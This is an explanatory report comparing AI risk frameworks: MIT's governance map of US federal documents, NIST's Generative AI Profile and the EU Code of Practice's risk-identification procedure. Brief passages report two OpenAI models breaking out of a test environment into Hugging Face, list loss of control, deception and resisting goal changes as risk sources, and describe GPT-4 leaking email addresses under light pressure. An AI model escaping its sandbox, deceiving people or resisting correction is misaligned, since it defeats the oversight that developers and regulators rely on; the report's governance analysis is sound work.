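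In October 2025, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) presented a pilot covering more than 950 of these documents. CSET explains that the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the documents at scale. An April 2026 update, which CSET announced in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), brought the total to over 1,000.

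The test used only six documents. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, appear in only about 1% of American federal documents on AI. Unless the team chose a document because it covered these risks, the test may not have shown whether any of the models could detect them.

The model scores each document from 1 to 3 for every subdomain. The definitions come from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

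| Score | Coverage | What the document contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No mention of the risk |
| 2 | Minimal | A brief mention, with no specific measures |
| 3 | Good | Clear and explicit measures, typically in at least a paragraph |

A bill warning that patients may trust chatbots too much would score 2 for over-reliance. It could score 3 if it also set out a mandatory procedure for a pharmacist to approve every dose a chatbot suggested.

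A high score doesn't mean a document is legally binding, because the archive includes proposed laws as well as enacted ones. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* uses a stricter scale, on which the top score requires provisions backed by enforcement. Only 2% of the scores reached that level, nearly all of them for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, lists the subdomains that the most and fewest AGORA documents cover:

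- **Most covered:** security vulnerabilities and attacks, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency
- **Least covered:** AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort, concentrated power, and environmental harm

Laws cover the first group more, probably because governments already had laws and technical standards on security and privacy that were easy to extend to AI. They had nothing similar for interactions between AI agents. Lawmakers may also consider the first group more urgent.

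"Governance failure" probably shouldn't rank near the top. It means that rules and oversight fail to keep pace with AI, so a document that only sets up an oversight board should not count as covering it. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the model applied the category too unreliably for its high ranking to be trusted. The project's newer notes still say that the model tends to overstate coverage in documents that use governance language.

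The results are also weak evidence about the rest of the world, because most of the documents come from the American federal government. A systematic validation study is under way, and meanwhile the MIT AI Risk Initiative relies on spot-checks to find mistakes. The model classifies text, the task for which Saeri and colleagues found language models more useful. But they had a person review each suggestion, so the map's counts deserve less confidence than theirs.

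### Misinformation, fraud, manipulation and over-reliance in federal documents

Hung and colleagues looked only at the 684 American federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows the results for the subdomains closest to the four threats.

| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
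|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 91 (13%) | 25 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 (19%) | 50 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) or 112 (16%) | 62 or 48 |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 82 (12%) | 24 |

Fraud has two possible results because of a mistake in the paper. Hung and colleagues number fraud and cyberattacks in the opposite order from the repository, and their appendix swaps the two descriptions, so readers can't tell from the paper which count belongs to which risk.

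By comparison, 332 documents mention security vulnerabilities in AI systems. Federal documents on AI are about four times as likely to mention attacks on a system as to mention people trusting it too much. Only 24 documents, or 3.5%, describe measures against over-reliance in any detail. Detail is scarce for other risks too. In every subdomain, fewer than half of the documents that mention a risk cover it well.

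The repository divides manipulation among several subdomains, so there is no single count of the documents that cover it. Political influence campaigns fall under disinformation, attempts to manipulate a particular person under fraud, and chatbots that manipulate people in pursuit of their own goals under the domain on AI system safety. Adding these counts would not give a total for manipulation, because one document can appear in several of them and many of the documents concern something else, such as surveillance. To find out how well federal documents cover manipulation, someone would have to reread them with that question in mind.

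A low count doesn't prove that a threat is legal or unregulated either, because AGORA usually leaves out general laws, even those that apply to AI. For example, the states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law, which typically would not appear in the archive. A company could make an expensive mistake by assuming that thin coverage on the map means it has no legal duties.

### Comparing federal attention with sectors at risk

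The same risk can matter much more in one sector than in another, so Hung and colleagues compared the documents with the views of 272 experts surveyed separately in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds so that the most famous person does not dominate. The experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each of the 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

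For each pair of a risk and a sector, Hung and colleagues calculate a divergence:

divergence = (v − 1) / 4 − s

Here v is the experts' rating, and s is the share of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. Subtracting 1 from the rating and dividing by 4 converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. If experts gave a sector a 5 and it appeared in 20% of those documents, the divergence would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A sector with a rating of 3 that appeared in 60% of them would have a divergence of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which means the sector gets more attention than its rating suggests.

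To get one score per sector, they square the 24 divergences, average them and take the square root. Squaring gives a few large gaps more influence than many small ones. It also removes the minus signs, so too much attention raises a sector's score just as too little does. Removing the signs probably makes little difference, because most of the divergences are positive.

A second version also takes detail into account. It replaces s with:

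coverage = √(s × d′), where d′ = 0.1 + 0.9d

The new term d is the share with good coverage among documents that mention both the risk and the sector. Multiplying the two numbers means a sector scores high only if documents cover it both often and in detail. The 0.1 prevents a sector that documents mention only briefly from scoring zero.

Finance and insurance had the largest divergence in the first version. Experts gave the sector a median rating of 5 on 17 of the 24 risks, but the sector appeared in fewer than 30% of the documents in every domain. With detail included, finance and health care had the largest divergences. Health care appeared in 170 of the 684 documents, compared with 392 for public administration and 415 for national security.

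Hung and colleagues say that the scores can only rank sectors, not measure the size of a gap in the law, because an expert's rating and a share of documents measure different things. So the scores do not mean that the government should write more AI rules for hospitals and banks than for everyone else. Hospitals and banks also have many general rules to follow already. The maker of the hospital app might find little federal text about chatbots and doses, but would still have to find out whether medical device rules applied.

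But general rules can miss problems specific to AI, such as decisions nobody can explain. The ranking gives regulators a reason to check whether existing health care and finance rules deal with those problems.

### Can a list be too reassuring?

Koessler and Schuett object that a taxonomy can look complete when it isn't. People who have worked through every heading may conclude they have found every threat and stop looking.

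Slattery and colleagues invite this mistake by suggesting that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, "ensuring comprehensive risk consideration before deployment". They also suggest that organisations document how they address each relevant subdomain, as evidence of due diligence. A company could add the notice "AI can make mistakes", tick "over-reliance" and never examine how its chatbot responds to a lonely user.

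The repository's history supports the objection. The 2024 version had no subdomain for multi-agent risks, so a company could have checked its chatbot against all 23 subdomains without considering what might happen when it dealt with other companies' AI agents. The repository also contains only risks that somebody has already listed, so comparing its 74 lists won't reveal a threat that all of them overlook.

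Since the first version, the number of entries has grown from about 770 to 1,725, but the team has added only one subdomain. This could mean the headings cover nearly everything people have thought of. But the team can also file a new threat under a heading as broad as "lack of capability or robustness" without anyone noticing that it is new.

But a team can't see what its list lacks without comparing it with others. Most lists left out over-reliance, and many of their makers probably didn't realise how common that omission was. The comparison also showed that only 7% of the lists include multi-agent risks, even though companies increasingly use AI agents.

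The objection therefore applies much more strongly to using the repository to prove that a search is finished than to using it to find gaps. A team that has nothing listed under a subdomain has a specific question to investigate, but filling in all 24 shows only that it had something to write under each heading. The hospital app's team would do better to hold its own session with the pharmacist and the nurse before opening the repository, because if they read the headings first, they may think only of threats that fit them.

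The team should also note in its register which version of the MIT repository it used. When MIT adds a subdomain, the register's owner will know that nobody has considered it yet.

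## The NIST profile: twelve risks linked to management actions

The Generative AI Profile, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024, lists twelve risks and 212 suggested actions, and tags each action with the risks it addresses. With MIT's database of mitigations, readers have to work out these links themselves. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurements and standards but has no power to make AI companies follow them.

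The profile appeared as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a title it shares with the older document that it supplements.

### From an executive order to a list

Congress asked for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* in a 2020 law. According to the framework, NIST worked on it for 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST published it in January 2023, and it covers AI of every kind. NIST calls a version adapted to one setting or technology a "profile", and in October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to have NIST write one for generative AI.

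NIST set up an open working group that collaborated online and covered only four subjects: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and content provenance (records of where content came from and how it has changed). NIST released a draft for comment in April 2024 and the final version on 26 July. Most of the suggested actions concern the same four subjects, so the choice of subjects affected the advice.

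NIST included only risks for which it thought there was already empirical evidence. DeepMind's team had kept "anticipated" risks in its list, but NIST left out speculative ones that might come with more advanced systems. Its list therefore has no entry for loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues cover.

NIST did not apply this rule strictly. Its entry on weapons begins with what AI "may" enable in the future, and the studies it cites found that language models gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine did. That evidence is now old, as Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 and weapons programmes show. A list limited to proven risks is easy to defend at publication, but it needs frequent revision in a field that changes this fast. NIST said that later versions might add risks, but *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) still used the 2024 list in mid-2026.

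### The twelve risks

| NIST's name | In plain words |
|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | Confident statements that are false |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, incitement, hate speech, and advice to harm oneself or break the law |
| Data Privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal information |
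| Environmental Impacts | Damage from the energy and computing that models need |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Worse results for some groups, or outputs that are too much alike |
| Human-AI Configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, treating it as human or becoming attached to it |
| Information Integrity | Easier production and spread of false or misleading content, by accident or on purpose |
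| Information Security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems |
| Intellectual Property | Copying of protected work, or exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Data, models and software from other firms that nobody has checked properly |

The profile lists the risks alphabetically, and weapons come first only because their category's name starts with C. NIST named some risks after an outcome, some after the thing at risk and some after a source, so the risks overlap, as DeepMind's areas do. For example, the wrong dose of meropenem is a confabulation, and the doctor's acceptance of it falls under human-AI configuration. If the error came from the third firm's drug database, it would also be a value chain problem.

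The NIST profile does not list fraud or manipulation as separate risks. It mentions fraudulent impersonation under information integrity and phishing under information security. None of the twelve definitions clearly covers a chatbot that manipulates its own user, although "emotional entanglement", part of human-AI configuration, comes close.

In a footnote, NIST suggests that organisations could regroup the risks as malfunction, misuse and systemic risk, a grouping partly derived from an early version of the report that Bengio chairs. The footnote lists data privacy under all three headings and human-AI configuration under misuse. Misuse seems the wrong category for over-reliance, since a doctor who trusts an answer too much means no harm. A company that followed the footnote might look for someone to blame when it should be redesigning its app.

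### Four ways to describe a risk

NIST also describes how risks vary along four dimensions. The last column applies them to the hospital app.

| Dimension | Possible answers | In the wrong-dose case |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the lifecycle | Design, development, deployment, operation or decommissioning | The weakness arises in development, and the harm occurs in operation |
| Scope | A model or system, a particular application, or the wider ecosystem | The model calculates badly, the app doesn't check the figure, and many hospitals use the same model |
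| Source | The model's design, training or operation, its inputs or outputs, human behaviour, or people's interaction with AI | The model gives a wrong figure, and a hurried doctor accepts it |
| Timescale | Abrupt or extended | One infusion does harm at once, while doctors lose practice at calculating doses over years |

A risk's scope affects what an organisation can do about it. The developer and the app maker can each fix their own product, but neither can do much when all of a country's hospitals depend on one model, a situation NIST calls an "algorithmic monoculture".

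NIST does not place the twelve risks on these dimensions, because the answers depend on the model and its use. This is reasonable, but it leaves much of the analysis to the reader. A company that copied only the twelve names into its risk register would have no record of where or when each harm might arise.

### Reading an action's code

The actions come in tables arranged by the older framework's four functions:

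- **Govern** (58 actions) covers policies, responsibilities and an organisation's attitude to safety.
- **Map** (39 actions) covers the system's purpose and setting, and the harms that might follow.
- **Measure** (72 actions) covers testing and tracking.
- **Manage** (43 actions) covers the response, including monitoring after release and shutting a system down.

Identification belongs mostly to Map, although some of it appears elsewhere. One Govern action, for example, recommends threat modelling.

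Each action's code shows its place in this structure. In GV-1.3-002, "GV" stands for Govern, "1.3" is a subcategory about matching the amount of risk management to the organisation's tolerance for risk, and "002" marks the second action in that subcategory. The recommended action is to set minimum performance standards and check them before deciding whether to deploy a system. It carries the tags for weapons, confabulation and dangerous content.

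Below each group of actions, NIST lists the kinds of work involved, such as "AI Development" or "Governance and Oversight". NIST warns that some of these labels won't fit every action in the group. For post-deployment monitoring, the labels include end users and affected communities as well as the people who operate the system. The labels describe tasks, which companies can divide in different ways, so the developer, the app maker and the hospital would still have to agree who does what.

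### Following confabulation to its actions

NIST defines confabulation as producing confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. It includes answers that contradict the user's prompt or the chatbot's own earlier statements. Some commenters had objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" make a system sound human, but "confabulation" comes from psychiatry and has much the same problem.

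Like DeepMind's team, NIST traces these errors to the way language models predict text. It adds that a model may invent reasoning or citations to support a wrong answer, which makes people more likely to trust the answer.

Eighteen actions carry the confabulation tag. Besides GV-1.3-002, these include:

- **MS-2.5-003:** Check the sources and citations in a system's answers, both before release and afterwards. The hospital app's team could open every reference that the chatbot gives for a dose and see whether it supports the figure.
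- **MG-4.1-002:** Set up monitoring after deployment, and evaluate whether the monitoring works. The team could plant a few known errors in a test version and see whether anyone reports them.

Another action, MS-2.5-001, is to avoid judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests. It would apply to a hospital that bought an app because the app's chatbot had done well on the three cases in the dosing study.

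### Following over-reliance to its actions

Over-reliance is one part of human-AI configuration, which NIST defines as arrangements or interactions in which people respond to an AI system inappropriately. The entry also covers the opposite mistake, algorithmic aversion, in which experts reject a system that would have helped them. Including both is useful because a hospital could eliminate over-reliance by discouraging doctors from using a good tool, which might leave patients worse off.

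Fifty-eight actions carry this tag. Here are three of them:

- **GV-3.2-003:** Write policies on acceptable use, including which questions a chatbot should refuse. The app maker might decide that the chatbot should never calculate a dose for a child with kidney failure.
- **MS-2.5-004:** Record each place where the interface makes the system seem human, for example by mentioning feelings. A developer could then remove some of them and test whether users become more careful.
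- **GV-1.7-002:** Consider users' emotional entanglement when retiring a system. A company that shuts down a companion chatbot overnight could hurt the people who depend on it most, which few engineers would think of when planning to switch off a server.

A fourth action, MP-5.1-003, recommends considering whether and how often to tell people that they are dealing with AI. It doesn't specify a frequency, and a notice alone may do little to reduce over-reliance.

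### What a search by tag can miss

In the April draft, NIST said it planned to put the profile online so that organisations could search the actions by keyword and risk. The hospital app's team could search for "confabulation" and use the 18 results as a to-do list.

That search would miss some of the most relevant actions. MP-2.3-001 recommends comparing a system's output with known correct answers, and MP-2.3-003 recommends fact-checking, but both have only the information integrity tag. No Map action has the confabulation tag.

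Over-reliance has a similar gap. MS-4.2-004 recommends recording when human operators override the system's decisions. These records could help a hospital detect over-reliance, because doctors who never override a chatbot that is sometimes wrong are probably trusting it too much. But NIST tags the action only with information integrity and suggests using the results to look for problems with content provenance. It puts the human-AI configuration tag on an action about documenting the instructions given to data annotators, which has little to do with how much doctors trust a chatbot.

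The working group's four subjects probably explain much of this. Information integrity has 73 tagged actions, more than any other risk, and many of them concern provenance. Environmental impacts have four. The number of actions is a poor guide to how serious a risk is, so a team would do better to read all 212 actions, which might take an afternoon, than to rely on the tags.

### What the profile leaves open

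The profile and the older framework are both voluntary, but Dhiman finds that American agencies and government buyers increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI law allowed companies to cite the framework in their defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. The government rescinded the executive order behind the profile in January 2025, but both documents remained available.

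NIST doesn't rank the actions by priority and says that not all of them apply to every organisation. A start-up with five employees has to choose for itself among checking citations, surveying users and measuring its model's carbon emissions. Estimates of the twelve risks' likelihood and severity could help it choose, but NIST doesn't give any.

NIST also doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. It recommends setting a minimum standard (GV-1.3-002) without proposing one, and having a plan to halt a system whose risk is "unacceptable" (GV-1.3-007). It gives some examples of unacceptable risk, such as severe harm that is already happening, but these would not help a hospital decide how many wrong doses are too many. A single threshold could hardly suit both a chatbot that recommends drugs and one that writes birthday poems. But without any threshold, two app makers could both follow the profile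 while one accepts ten times as many errors as the other.

Auditors face a related difficulty. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, argue that most risk lists stop at naming a risk and don't show how to test for it. They demonstrate the missing steps with leaks of personal information, which they match to NIST's data privacy entry. They use published test results for an early version of GPT-4 that had email addresses in its context:

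| Examples of disclosure shown to the model | How often it revealed an address | Severity (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The grade depends on the worst result, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. Averaging the three rates would give 45% and hide that the model's protection failed as soon as someone put a little pressure on it.

The severity thresholds are the auditors' first attempt, and another firm could reasonably choose different ones. Eticas also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it publishes part of its list freely but keeps most of its testing methods private. But the criticism fits the profile well, because NIST recommends measuring almost everything and rarely says which results should cause concern.

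### The dispute over misinformation

In July 2025, the White House used its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The Trump administration said it wanted to keep government policy from interfering with free expression, and to ensure that AI bought by the government "objectively reflects truth rather than social engineering agendas".

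The plan's concern seems to be that if a government agency lists misinformation as a risk, even in voluntary guidance, companies may suppress lawful opinions to satisfy the agency. The plan does not claim that false information is harmless.

NIST had explained a year earlier why it included misinformation. Generative AI makes it easier to spread falsehoods on a large scale, both deliberately and by mistake, and people may stop trusting accurate information as a result. Its example was a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread widely and briefly pushed down the stock market.

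The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objected to the planned removals about a week after the plan came out, arguing that they would weaken America's ability to lead on important social problems linked to AI. It welcomed other parts of the plan, including research on how to interpret and control AI. In its objection, FAS mentioned diversity and climate change but not misinformation, so the objection is weak evidence of support for keeping the misinformation category.

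The profile's actions give some support to both sides. Many of the actions tagged with information integrity only involve recording where content came from, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether an opinion is true. A provenance record would have helped people recognise the fake Pentagon picture without restricting what they could say about it. But MG-3.2-005 recommends filters to stop a system from generating, among other things, "false" content. Someone has to decide what counts as false, and on a disputed political question that decision could exclude legitimate views.

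In August 2026, more than a year after the plan, NIST was still revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to a notice in the document that repeated the instruction. NIST's topic page on AI, updated on 30 September and now titled *Super intelligence*, still lists the framework.

NIST's newer work has concentrated on security, incidents and dangerous capabilities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents, open for comment until 18 December. On 24 November, NIST requested comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities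 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

The White House's instruction names the older framework and doesn't mention the 2024 profile. If NIST applied the instruction to the profile too, it would have to rewrite the entry on information integrity, and perhaps those on bias and the environment. The confabulation entry could stay as it is, because its definition doesn't use the word "misinformation", so a hospital would still find an entry that covers a chatbot giving the wrong dose. False content that slowly erodes public trust without injuring anyone in particular would be a harder case, because information integrity is the only one of the twelve entries that clearly covers it.

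## The EU Code of Practice: threat identification as a legal duty

NIST can only recommend that companies look for risks, but the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to do so since August 2025. The Act gives few instructions on how, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, sets out a procedure in which a developer lists possible risks, decides which of them are "systemic" in the Act's sense, and adds four compulsory ones.

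### Which developers have the duty

The duty depends on the model behind a chatbot. According to CSET (2025), the EU treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and as posing systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵, or ten trillion trillion. Older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already above the higher threshold. A model above that threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can try to show that it doesn't.

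If the maker of the hospital app only paid for access to a model, the model's developer would have this duty, but the app maker would not. The developer also has to consider the software that other firms will build around its model, as far as it can reasonably foresee. Its analysis could therefore include an app that recommends drug doses, even if the two companies have no contact.

Computation is a rough guide to what a model can do. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, because the Act concerns risks specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computation threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or take capabilities into account. Otherwise, a company whose model was far behind the best might have to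 study whether that model could escape human control.

### A voluntary code for a compulsory duty

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act still requires a developer that refuses to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to show in another way that it has done so. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. CSET describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is obeying the Act. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated more cautiously that adherence would not be conclusive evidence of compliance.

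The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the remaining signatories are small, and some probably have no model above the higher threshold, so the safety chapter would not apply to them. The number of signatures therefore probably overstates how many companies follow the procedure.

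### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to take specific measures and restrict access to the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

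The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler found the Office much more cooperative during the grace period.

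Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. The questions are mostly about controls, and she gave no indication that the Commission asked how developers had chosen which risks to assess.

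The requests followed several security incidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously linked a possible recall to particular incidents publicly.

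The AI Office may not have enough people to check much of what it receives. The Code's chairs recommended 100 staff for its safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 in late July 2026.

### How a developer builds its list

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, the developer compiles a list of possible risks of five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to draw on the examples in an appendix, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and false content. It also has to consider what it has learned from monitoring earlier models, from serious incidents and near misses, and from any warnings from the AI Office.

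The developer then examines the nature of each candidate. Three characteristics are essential, and all of them come from the Act's definition of systemic risk:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market. Under the Act, this can result from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to such things as public health and fundamental rights.
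- The impact can spread at scale across the value chain, the series of firms that build on a model and sell the results.

The Code lists six further characteristics as "contributing", including how quickly the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it. A risk doesn't need all of them, but the Code doesn't specify how many are enough.

The developer also looks for the sources of each risk. The Code lists 37 such sources as a starting point.

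| Kind of source | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Deceiving people; operating autonomously; using software tools |
| Propensities | 10 | Making things up; discriminatory bias; resisting changes to its goals |
| Affordances and context | 13 | The number of users; how the developer releases the model; how easily someone can remove its safeguards |

Ziosi and colleagues found that companies treat affordances less systematically than capabilities and propensities. Signatories to the Code have less excuse for this, because the Code lists nearly as many sources of risk that concern a model's setting as concern its abilities.

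After this analysis, the developer decides which candidates are systemic risks of its model. Whatever it decides, it then adds the four "specified" risks.

### The four compulsory risks

| Risk | What the developer must consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes such weapons much easier to obtain or more destructive, or could enable an accident |
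| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power grids |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model enables someone to distort beliefs or behaviour strategically, by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions |

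The report by Bengio and colleagues also includes all four risks, but not under "systemic risks", and the EU does not make it compulsory to identify any of the risks the report does list there. A company that matched the two documents by searching for "systemic" would therefore pair the wrong entries.

The definitions also exclude many of the most common ways chatbots do harm. A romance scammer who manipulates a few dozen lonely people is excluded because the victims are not a large population. The extortionist who took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company comes closer to the definition of cyber offence, although a developer could dispute whether the attack was "large-scale". The wrong dose of meropenem fits none of the four definitions. The Code lists making things up as a propensity, and therefore as a possible source of systemic risk, but the developer would have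 to identify the resulting harm on its own.

A developer might well not treat dangerous medical advice as a frontier risk, because the Act covers risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and better models tend to make fewer arithmetic mistakes. But if people check a model less as it improves, as Weidinger and colleagues argued, the developer has some reason to include such advice.

### Emotional dependence as a candidate

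Public mental health is one of the appendix's examples, so a developer of a popular chatbot would almost certainly have to include emotional dependence on its first list. OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment would by itself justify adding it. Whether it stays on the list depends on the three essential characteristics.

The harm can clearly spread through the value chain, because other firms build companion apps on the same models. Its impact on the EU market is harder to judge. If a chatbot had 50 million weekly users in the EU and 0.15% of them showed signs of attachment, that would be 75,000 people. The Code sets no numerical threshold for a significant impact, so one developer might consider this significant, while another might argue that attachment isn't dependence and that nobody knows how many of the 75,000 come to any harm.

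The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is the most likely to exclude emotional dependence, because people have become attached to chatbots much weaker than today's. On a strict reading, "specific to" rules out any harm that a model without those capabilities can also cause, including emotional dependence. A looser reading would include harms that advanced capabilities make considerably worse. Emotional dependence could then qualify, since people may become more attached to a model that remembers months of conversation and speaks in a natural voice than to one that keeps no memory between conversations.

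The Code gives the looser reading some support. It tells developers to resolve doubts about the appendix in good faith, considering the Act's definition and the probability and severity of the harm. It also invokes the precautionary principle where the data are too poor for a complete assessment, as they are here. But in an accompanying statement, the Code's chairs asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier, which favours the strict reading.

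The contributing characteristics don't resolve the disagreement either.

| Characteristic | Does emotional dependence have it? |
|---|---|
| Grows with capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier | Perhaps, if better memory and voices strengthen attachment |
| Grows with the model's reach | Yes, since more users will include more vulnerable people |
| Can happen faster than anyone can respond | Mostly no, since it tends to build up over weeks |
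| Can trigger other systemic risks | Perhaps, since dependent users may be easier to manipulate |
| Is hard or impossible to reverse | Sometimes; taking the chatbot away may itself hurt people |
| A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | Perhaps, since one company's update can change millions of conversations |

The clearest "yes" is for reach, or how popular a product is. A mediocre model in a very popular app could cause more dependence than a much better one that few people use.

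Looking for sources of risk is more useful to the developer, because the sources suggest what it could change. Several of the listed sources fit, such as the ability to persuade, the number of users and "inappropriate use", which would cover people treating a general chatbot as their therapist. Flattery is not among the ten listed propensities, though the developer could add it.

So two developers could follow every step with the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about emotional dependence. The one that includes it takes on much more work, described below, while the other can stop there. A developer has to describe its identification process to the AI Office and justify the systemic risks it found, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to list each candidate risk it rejected and explain why. Unless the AI Office asks, it may never learn that the second developer considered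 emotional dependence and rejected it.

### What follows once a risk is on the list

For every systemic risk, Measure 2.2 requires the developer to write scenarios in which the harm could happen. The developer chooses their number and level of detail, as long as both are "appropriate". A scenario for emotional dependence could describe a firm that builds a companion app on the model and advertises it to teenagers. The companion remembers everything a girl tells it, and over two months she stops seeing her friends. Then the firm switches to a cheaper model, and she loses the character she knew.

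The developer next analyses the risk. It gathers evidence from sources such as research papers, incident databases and interviews with ordinary people, and it tests the model with state-of-the-art methods. It also traces how the model could lead to the harm. The Code calls this "risk modelling" because "threat modelling", the term many people would use, has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. Finally, the developer estimates how likely and severe the harm is, in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high".

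Testing for emotional dependence would be difficult. The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days, or four weeks, to design, run and analyse most evaluations, but the girl in the scenario talks to her companion for two months. Testers could simulate long conversations, or measure something quicker to observe, such as how often the model discourages a user from seeing friends. The best evidence would probably still come from watching how people use the model after its release, which the Code requires.

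The developer then compares its estimate with acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. Companies already publish safety frameworks that use such thresholds. Tiers don't suit emotional dependence well because it varies so much with who is using the chatbot. The Code allows other criteria for risks the developer has identified itself, so the developer might set a limit on the share of users who show signs of dependence. The developer also has to leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed something or its safeguards stop working.

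Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, but as CSET points out, it has to set the criteria in advance, which makes them harder to relax when a release date is near. If the risk is too high, the developer has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and start again from risk identification. To reduce the risk of emotional dependence, it could train the model not to claim that it misses people, or give companion apps access in stages.

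The developer puts the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It includes the results of every relevant evaluation, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each, so that officials can see examples of what the model did. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report every six months, and sooner if something undermines its reasoning, such as a serious incident or a new kind of use.

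Incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Time to send a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

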